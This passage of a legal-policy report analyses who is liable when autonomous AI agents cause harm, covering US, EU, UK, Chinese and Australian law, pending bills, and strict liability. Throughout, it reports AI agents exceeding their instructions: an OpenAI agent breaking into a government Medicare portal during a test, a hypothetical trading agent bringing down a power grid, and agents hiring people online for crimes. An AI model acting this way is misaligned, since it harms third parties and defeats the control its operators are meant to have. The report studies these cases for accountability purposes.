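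Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar gap. Its basic offence applies to someone who intends to access a program or data and knows they have no permission. A second offence covers recklessness, but HSF Kramer reads it as applying to someone who knows their act is unauthorised and is reckless about the damage. On that reading, it would not cover an operator who had no idea what the agent was doing.

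The gap could extend beyond computers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction and hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. The user did not intend a crime, the people hired may not know they are committing one, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind in law. Krook proposes new offences, some based on recklessness or strict liability.

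The first American appeal ruling on AI agents and the CFAA, from the Ninth Circuit, dealt with an easier case. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop for its users. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet covertly entered password-protected customer accounts. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit helped Amazon's case. It held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though Facebook's users had shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 a district court found "strong evidence" of unlawful access and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*.

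On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as reasoning that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, it is "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented.

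In that case, the agent took its users to Amazon, as they wanted. The ruling did not settle who "accesses" a computer when an agent breaks into one that its user never mentioned. If the user still counted as the one accessing it, the law would hold responsible someone who plainly did not intend the access, and the developer would be even harder to hold liable. The ruling would be less useful to OpenAI in the 2026 intrusions, because OpenAI's own staff had set the tasks.

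### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In October 2026 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced a bill to close this gap. As MeriTalk describes it, the AI Agent Accountability Act would treat the two main parties differently:

- **Operators** would come under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

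Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either party. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time".

The bill would largely replace intent with carelessness as the test for developers' liability. Leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing about those skills, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Because "reason to know" would be enough, a company could not protect itself by not testing. The rule for operators is less clear, because recklessness normally means that a person consciously ignored a risk, and a court would have to decide what it means for an agent to cause damage recklessly.

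The strongest objection concerns the bill's criminal penalties. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event on 13 October, which was about rogue agents in general, warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent had broken the law. They accepted that some criminal statutes require only recklessness. The bill would apparently go further and punish a developer for inadequate safeguards, which is close to punishing ordinary negligence. Negligence is a reasonable basis for making a company pay compensation, but sending an executive to prison for it is harsh, especially while experts disagree about which safeguards work.

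### Fault liability in China

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts to apply ordinary fault liability to harm involving AI unless an existing law provides otherwise. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, the potential risks, the steps taken to prevent harm, and how far each party could foresee and control the risks. The court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. Its opinions guide judges on existing law rather than creating new law, but they carry considerable authority.

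The Hangzhou Internet Court had already taken this approach in a case about a chatbot. In June 2025 the chatbot gave the wrong location for a campus to a man looking up universities for a sibling. When he objected, it insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*.

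The court applied fault liability. Sixth Tone explains that it classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered actual harm. He failed to do so, and the court also held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the decision to January 2026 and says it is final because neither side appealed. The case confirms the fault standard but hardly tests it, since a wrong address did the user no real damage.

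An American judge would ask much the same questions about care. The main difference is that American law is less uniform, because each state has its own tort law and juries decide many cases. A developer whose model does damage in 20 states may therefore face 20 versions of the rules.

### The Medicare portal case

Services Australia could prove that OpenAI's agent broke into its statistics portal, and no outsider's wrongdoing came between the agent and the harm. It would also have a fair argument that OpenAI breached its duty of care, because one of the company's teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about three weeks earlier. OpenAI could answer that a research task about medical spending looked much safer than a hacking exercise. But the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute before it broke into the portal. A control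 that stopped a run after such an attempt would have prevented the break-in, and would probably have cost little compared with the harm that agents of this kind can do. Services Australia would need OpenAI's records to find out whether the company had such a control or ignored an alert.

The claim would most likely fail because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan discusses an almost identical example, in which a model repeatedly enters somebody's online database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself. He thinks American tort law offers the owner no remedy unless a court creates a new duty modelled on the CFAA. An Australian court might be more generous, but it would also start out reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. OpenAI could add that the government needed to replace the old portal anyway. OpenAI may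 also have been careless in delaying its report of the breach, but there is little sign that the delay increased the government's costs.

A claim based on intent would also fail, because nobody at OpenAI chose the break-in. Under ordinary negligence law, OpenAI would probably owe nothing for the Medicare breach, even if it had been careless. It would probably have to pay if the same carelessness had let an agent shut down a hospital's equipment and injure a patient. A law like the Hawley-Murphy bill would improve Services Australia's position, because it would make a developer liable for hacking losses without requiring intent or physical damage.

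## AI systems as defective products

In a product liability claim, the victim has to prove a defect rather than carelessness. The blackout victims could therefore avoid much of the argument over test plans and staff messages, but only if the law treats a trained model as a product and some of its behaviour as a defect.

### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if a worker left out a screw and the handle comes off, because it departs from the maker's design. If every kettle of that model tips over when full, the design is defective. If the kettle gives off dangerous fumes when someone descales it with bleach, and the maker never warned of this, the lack of a warning is the defect.

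Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI, because copying a model normally produces an identical model. But some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, a claimant could argue that it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from such a document, much as a kettle with a loose handle departs from its design drawings. If accepted, this argument would help victims, because American courts impose liability for manufacturing defects however careful the maker was. But a court would probably answer that the developer released exactly the model it had trained, so any defect is in the design.

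Warnings mainly protect people who use a product. A developer can warn the electricity trader that the agent may go beyond its instructions, and the trader can then supervise the agent more closely, but the families in country C will never see the warning. Most claims about autonomous action will therefore be about design. American states use two main tests for design defects.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This works well for gross misbehaviour. The owner of the stationery shop did not expect an agent to break into a computer during a price check, and no expert needs to explain why. The test works badly for technical questions, such as how often a trading agent may misjudge the limits of a power grid, because ordinary people have no expectations about them. It will also protect victims less if agents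 break into computers so often that consumers come to expect it.

Under the other test, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. In a case about a car, an engineer might show that the fuel tank should have been further from the bumper. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than direct design. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and an expert can rarely say which of them to change. The claimant would do better to propose a safeguard around the model, such as requiring a person to approve any trade above a certain size.

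Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, showing that a safer design was available may not prove causation. Suppose the trading agent, given the same instruction 1,000 times, takes the dangerous step in three runs, and a cheap safeguard would cut this to one. The safeguard would prevent two out of three such accidents, so it would more likely than not have prevented this one. If it cut the number only to two, it would prevent one in three, and the claimant would ordinarily lose even though the product could have been safer. To get these figures, the claimant's expert needs access to the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

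The alternative design test weighs cost against risk, much as the Hand formula does. In states that use it, a design defect claim is therefore closer to a negligence claim than the phrase "strict liability" suggests.

### The chatbot lawsuits

American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Chatbot makers can argue that their systems also supply only information.

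The best-known test of that argument is a case against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Conway's ruling concerned only whether the case could continue, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

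Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had discussed it with ChatGPT for months. They claim negligence as well as strict liability for defective design and inadequate warnings. OpenAI denied causing the son's death and blamed his misuse of the product. Other plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company in November 2025.

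In a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, St. Clair alleges all three kinds of defect. According to *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026), she claims that xAI's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images when users asked it to. She sued only the company, not the users, who would normally be the obvious wrongdoers.

These lawsuits are an imperfect guide to how courts would treat autonomous action by an AI system. A court should find it easier to treat a break-in as something a product did, because a break-in is not an idea or an expression. But people at Character.AI decided how the app would check ages, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided that an agent should enter the Medicare portal. A claimant would have to point to a missing safeguard instead.

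### The AI LEAD Act

A bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025 would make AI systems products under American federal law. According to a Mondaq commentary, the AI LEAD Act would treat the parties as follows:

- **Developers** could be liable for a defective design if the claimant proved that a reasonable alternative was feasible. They could also be liable for failing to warn, for breaking an express promise about the product, and under strict liability.
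- **Deployers**, or operators, could be liable if they substantially modified a system without the developer's permission or intentionally misused it. Otherwise they could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

Under the bill, victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court, and developers could not use their terms of service to take away users' rights. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law, which could be unfair, according to the commentary.

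The most useful provision for victims of autonomous action would let a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if defects ordinarily cause harm of that kind. A business could then use the break-in itself as evidence of a defect. The solvency condition, however, could let an operator leave the case before the claim bankrupts the developer, because a developer with $10 billion is still solvent on the day it receives a claim for $30 billion. This would matter if the operator were a large bank, but not much if it were a small trading firm.

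### The EU's revised directive

European law is closer to true strict liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that a company places on the market or first uses commercially after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date a day earlier.

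Models already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An old model can come under the new rules if an update or its own continuous learning changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

Under the new directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Information is not a product, so a chatbot's dangerous advice could lead to a dispute in Europe like the one over the mushroom encyclopedia.

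A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard depends on what the public is entitled to expect, so it need not fall just because accidents become common. Courts must consider how the product can foreseeably be used and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety. One of the directive's recitals adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Recitals are introductory passages that guide interpretation and are not binding rules, but this one contradicts the responsibility-gap argument almost explicitly.

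A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. AI developers often cannot use this defence, because a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can always update it.

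### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim, not companies or public bodies. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. They can recover for destroyed or corrupted data only if they do not use the data professionally. For example, if an agent wrecks a computer on which a freelance photographer keeps a client's wedding album and family holiday pictures, the photographer can recover for the computer and the holiday pictures but not for the album.

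Data leaks, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive, which leaves out most of the damage that AI agents did in 2026. For the losses it does cover, the directive abolishes both the old €500 threshold for property claims and the limits on a producer's total liability, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes.

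### Proving a defect

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting its records, and the court can require it to present them in a form people can understand. This is a large change for countries whose courts have rarely ordered disclosure.

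The European Parliament and Council also told courts to presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

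Courts can also presume causation on the last ground, or if the damage is typical of a defect the claimant has proved. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. A claimant who relies on complexity does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its features make the case hard to prove. The effect may be modest in countries where "more likely than not" is already enough, but many continental courts normally require more certainty.

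### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, knowledge that becomes available during that period also counts, so a developer that hosts a model has to keep up with new research.

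The defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not whether anyone knew how to fix it. AI developers already know that agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, but cannot reliably prevent it. If a court treats this tendency as the defect, the defence fails. A developer would instead define the defect as the precise sequence of steps that caused the accident, which nobody had seen before. Parties to negligence claims argue about foreseeability in the same way, but under this defence the developer has the burden of proof.

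Member states may depart from the defence. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Hungary restricts it for medicines. They also found that Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from their draft rules on difficulties of proof. This change makes the presumption easier to obtain and may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids states to adopt rules stricter or more lenient than its own.

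### Manufacturers outside the EU

A victim can sue a foreign manufacturer but may struggle to collect damages, so the directive also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. If neither exists, the victim can claim from a company that stores and dispatches the goods. A distributor is liable if it is asked to name someone further up the supply chain and does not do so within a month.

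These rules suit physical goods shipped into the EU. If a European firm uses an American model over the internet, there may be no warehouse or separate importer to hold liable. The authorised representative is a more promising defendant, because the EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one. But the representative could be a small office with few assets, and the families in the blackout case need billions.

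### Which countries are ready

At least four of the 27 member states have passed their laws. Hungary did so in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026, according to Lanphear and colleagues. Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and safety authorities. In an AI case, these third parties might include a testing contractor or a cloud company.

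Other countries will be late. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland listed France and Spain among the countries that had reported no significant progress.

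A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. While a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a victim there can ask the courts to interpret the old law in line with the directive, as far as the old law's wording allows, or try to recover the loss from the state.

Britain is considering a similar change. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

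### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, which the product directive leaves to national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. Both businesses and individuals could have used these rules, for any kind of loss that national law recognises.

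In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and formally withdrew it later that year. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, links the decision to worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. The withdrawal matters most to victims the product directive excludes. A European company in Hugging Face's position, for example, would have to prove fault under ordinary national rules, with no special help from EU law.

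### The blackout case

Suppose that countries B and C are both in the EU and a court applies the directive. (Whether it would is a separate question about cross-border claims.) The families of the 120 people who died would have a good case against the developer, because the public is surely entitled to expect that an agent told to cut costs will not bring down a power grid. The developer would deny that there was an obvious malfunction, since the model had no bug and was following its instruction. The families could instead rely on the complexity of the case, and would then need to show only that a defect was likely.

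The developer could not reduce what it owes the families by blaming the trading firm for poor supervision, because another party's contribution to an accident does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. If the firm had built its own trading system around the model, it could also be liable as the manufacturer of that system, and the two companies would then be jointly and severally liable.

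The directive would apply to only part of the $30 billion. Suppose that deaths, injuries and damage to homes account for $3 billion, and losses to businesses and public bodies for the other $27 billion. The developer's $10 billion would be enough to pay the $3 billion in full. But if the businesses also won claims in negligence, they would compete for the same money, and the directive does not give the families priority.

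The result could be quite different if country B were outside the EU. The directive applies to products that a company supplies or first uses on the EU market. A developer that had never sold the model to anyone in the EU could argue that the product had never reached that market, even though the blackout affected the EU.

### The Medicare portal case

Services Australia would have to rely on Australian law, which borrowed much of its product liability regime from the 1985 directive. Australian law treats software as goods, but the regime protects injured individuals and people who lose household goods or private buildings, not a government agency that had to investigate a breach and replace its website. The manufacturer must also have supplied the goods in trade or commerce.

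An equivalent European agency's claim would also fail under the EU's new directive, for three reasons, each sufficient on its own: the agency is not a natural person, it uses its data professionally, and copying data is not destruction or corruption.

If the agent was running on a model that was not yet for sale, OpenAI could also argue that it had never placed the model on the market. It would have to prove this, and also that it had not put the model into service, which means a first commercial use in the EU. A claimant might reply that a company testing a model it intends to sell is already using it commercially. The directive's examples of products put into service without a prior sale are lifts, machinery and medical devices, which do not settle whether such testing counts. American product liability also generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution.

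Because of this limit, a developer might escape product liability even if an unreleased model seriously injured someone during a test, and the victim would again have to prove carelessness.

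## Strict liability for the most dangerous models

American law treats blasting rock as an abnormally dangerous activity, and anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. If the law treated building the most dangerous models the same way, someone injured during a test of an unreleased model would not have to prove carelessness.

### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

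In the 1860s a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but Fletcher sued him and won. In 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does, even if they were not careless. The House of Lords agreed in 1868, although Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

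English courts have since narrowed *Rylands v. Fletcher*. A claimant now has to show an extraordinary use of land and a foreseeable type of damage, and cannot recover for personal injury. In 1994 the High Court of Australia absorbed the rule into ordinary negligence.

The doctrine has done better in the United States, where the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, sets it out in its Restatements. These summaries of the common law do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. The second Restatement lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

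- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the place is suitable for it
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The third Restatement reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving meets neither very well, since most road accidents involve a careless driver and almost everyone drives.

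### Whether frontier AI qualifies

The fullest case for strict liability for frontier AI (the most capable models) appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 with a summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The institute argues that frontier models can cause catastrophes, that reasonable care cannot remove the risk, that a few companies create and profit from it, and that victims cannot prove fault because those companies hold the evidence. It concludes that the developers should pay without proof of fault.

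Developers can't easily deny that the risk is grave, because their own top executives have spoken publicly about the dangers, as *Product liability*, an editorial carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next, points out. But a judge would also ask how likely a catastrophe is. Quarry owners know roughly how often a blast throws rock onto a neighbour's roof, whereas the break-ins of 2026 did little damage and don't allow anyone to estimate how often disasters will happen. The kind of harm matters too. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) supports strict liability but concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not of data theft or financial loss.

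The claim about care is harder to assess. The OpenAI breaches are a rather poor example of a risk that precautions cannot fully remove, although Porcaro calls them "a perfect example", because OpenAI was testing its models with few safeguards and had warnings weeks beforehand. In 1990 the American judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a chemical company whose product had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because care could have prevented the leak and he saw no reason to go beyond negligence. OpenAI could use the same reasoning. The institute also blurs the point in its summary by arguing that AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care, since a company that fails to take care is already liable in negligence. Strict liability is meant for accidents that happen even when a developer has used every known safeguard. Such accidents are quite possible,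 because no developer can yet reliably stop its agents from breaking rules to finish a task.

Whether AI is too common for strict liability depends on which activity the court considers. Only a few companies train frontier models, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines using AI agents in more and more of their operations. Under a comment in the third Restatement, supplying electricity counts as common even if a single company serves the whole town, because the wires run to most buildings and nearly everyone benefits. A developer would say the same of its models. The victims would answer that the relevant activity is training a new and more powerful model, which remains rare. On the ordinary wording of the Restatement, the developer probably has the stronger argument once its model is in general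 use, while the victims probably do if the harm occurs during an internal test.

A legislature can impose strict liability without meeting the Restatement's criteria, and it can later reverse that choice. DT Next's editorial cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation. Most American states later returned to negligence for damage on the ground, as flying became safer and more familiar.

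Fault is hard to prove, but that difficulty is not among the Restatement's factors, and lawmakers could ease it by other means, such as the EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions. Even under strict liability, some problems of proof would remain. For example, the victim of a blackout would still have to show that the model caused it. But a developer that owes compensation whether or not it knew of a risk has less reason to avoid looking for one.

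Together, these points make it unlikely that a court would extend the doctrine to AI break-ins on its own initiative. The case for a statute is stronger, and it is also supported by an economic argument that does not depend on the doctrine's history.

### Shavell's argument about activity levels

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that the number of accidents depends on both how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Negligence law is good at encouraging care but bad at limiting the amount of activity, because a defendant who takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many accidents still happen.

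Suppose a developer can rent its trading agent to firms in up to four electricity markets. The first market would earn it $10 million a year after costs, including the cost of every reasonable precaution. The second would add $6 million, the third $3 million and the fourth $1 million. Even with the precautions, the agent would cause an expected $4 million of harm a year to strangers in each market it enters.

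| Markets | Developer's profit before paying for harm | Expected harm | What is left after paying for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 2 | $16 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $19 million | $12 million | $7 million |
| 4 | $20 million | $16 million | $4 million |

Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing, so it enters all four markets, even though the fourth brings it only $1 million and costs strangers $4 million. Under strict liability, it enters only two, which is also best for society as a whole if only the developer benefits. A court applying negligence could in theory hold that entering the fourth market was itself careless, but courts usually examine how a defendant ran its business and seldom ask whether it should have done less business.

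This matters a lot for AI agents because a developer can run another thousand copies of an agent far more easily than a mining company can open another quarry.

Shavell's argument also applies to potential victims, who have less reason to reduce their own exposure if the developer pays for everything. A court can reduce the damages awarded to a hospital that carelessly failed to maintain its backup generator, but it will not consider whether the hospital should have relied less on electricity. So strict liability works best where the injurer's level of activity matters more than the victim's. That is surely true for the families in the blackout case, who could hardly have lived without power.

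### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The bill would apply strict liability only to catastrophes. A model must cause at least one of these outcomes:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models, and property damage also adds up over 12 months. One family's claim can therefore depend, oddly, on harm to strangers. If a developer's models kill 60 people in March, the victims' families have to prove fault or a defect. If the models kill another 40 people in an unrelated accident in November, the total reaches 100 and the March families can apparently claim without that proof.

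Only a "frontier AI developer" can be liable, meaning a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that develops, maintains or controls a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The figure is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. The bill applies this threshold to the developer rather than the model, so a company that has crossed it once would also be liable for its smaller models if they were dangerous enough. The institute's summary differs, describing the bill as covering models trained above the threshold. The bill's rule is better, because improved training methods let developers build strong models with less computation. It would still miss a company that had built a dangerous model without ever crossing the threshold.

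If one company trains a base model and another frontier developer gives it further training, both are in the "chain of development" and are jointly and severally liable. They divide the damages between themselves according to how far each company's work caused the harm. A company is not part of the chain if its contribution was too remote.

The bill has a separate rule for open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and alter. The developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years. The word "foreseeable" brings back an argument that strict liability was supposed to avoid, because a developer would accept that people might remove its safeguards but deny that anyone could have foreseen what a particular group then built. The bill also puts anyone who releases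 weights in the ordinary chain of development, which has no five-year limit, and leaves unclear how the two rules interact.

Everyone else in the supply chain is exempt from the new liability unless a frontier developer controls them. The exemption covers operators, businesses that build products around a model, resellers, cloud companies, suppliers of data and tools, users and universities. Victims could still sue any of them in negligence or under other existing law. This resembles channelling in nuclear law, which puts all liability for an accident on one named party, but it is less complete because victims keep these other claims.

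Developers could not undo this arrangement by contract. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The bill would void any promise by a customer to reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the Act, even a promise made before the accident. It would also override clauses that force victims into arbitration or limit what they can recover. A customer's promise to cover ordinary negligence claims would apparently remain valid.

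Like California's AB 316, the bill rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously, but it also rules out the defence that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill makes no exception for harm caused by criminals who misuse a model, so a court would have to decide whether the model "caused" an attack that a person planned. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance.

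### The two cases under the model bill

The blackout killed 120 people and disrupted a power grid, so it meets two of the thresholds. If the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, the families would only need to show that the model brought the grid down, without proving carelessness or a defect. The trading firm would be exempt from this claim, but the families would lose little because the firm has only $200 million.

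The shop that lost a day's sales has a less certain claim. The bill makes developers pay for "all catastrophic harm", which it defines as harm that results in one of the listed outcomes. A judge could read that as including lost sales, or could follow the common law, which generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss. If lost sales count, the families would have to share the developer's assets with every business in country C.

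A state that adopted the bill would also let its courts hear an unusually wide range of cases, because the Act applies if the model was available in the state, even if the harm happened elsewhere. If Oregon adopted the bill, for example, the families could invoke the Act because people there could use the model, although a court might refuse to hear a case about a foreign blackout.

The Medicare portal breach almost certainly falls below the thresholds. Nobody died or was hurt, the government's costs were far below $1 billion, and a website of aggregate health statistics is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. OpenAI's use of the model in an internal test would probably not matter, since the bill covers development and training as well as release. This is an advantage over product liability, but only for victims of harm that meets the thresholds. Strict liability doctrine without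 the bill would not help Services Australia either, given the Australian High Court's 1994 decision and the traditional American requirement of physical harm.

### The shield that Illinois considered

The opposite approach is to protect developers from liability for catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have done this. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI testified in its favour.

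Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model's test results, and had followed the protocol until it released the model. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify instead by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The whole law would lapse if federal rules came to overlap with it.

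A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either the model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The second way, autonomous action, covers almost exactly the circumstances in which the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability.

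The shield would have had strange effects. A developer whose carelessness led an agent to kill 50 people could be sued, but might owe nothing if the agent killed 150. In the blackout case, the developer could use the shield if the trading agent had hacked into the grid's controls, because that would be a crime for a human. If the agent had only made lawful but disastrous trades, the developer could face an ordinary negligence claim. The developer had to follow its protocol only until release, so it might keep its protection even if it ignored an alert the following month.

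There is a reasonable argument for some kind of safe harbour. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, they would have a strong reason to publish their safety procedures, and a jury could not decide after a disaster that a widely accepted precaution had been inadequate. The argument would be more convincing if somebody had to approve each developer's safety protocol. SB 3444 listed the topics a protocol should cover but set no minimum standard, so each developer would largely have set the conditions for its own immunity.

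Anthropic opposed SB 3444. According to Fortune (2026), Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said that good transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour either. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards harmonised safety standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the liability provision as an endorsement. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), which quotes the testimony, adds that both companies had endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. It requires frontier developers to publish how they meet industry safety standards, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

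### Drafts in Congress and a law in Vietnam

Liability has unusually broad political support in Washington, though people mean different things by it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, Eastland reports, while legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Many Democrats want both new liability law and new safety rules. The party takes control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and is preparing bills that cover company liability, among other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

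Two proposals deal with harm to third parties. One is the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A law can make suing easier and still base liability on fault, for instance by shifting the burden of proof.

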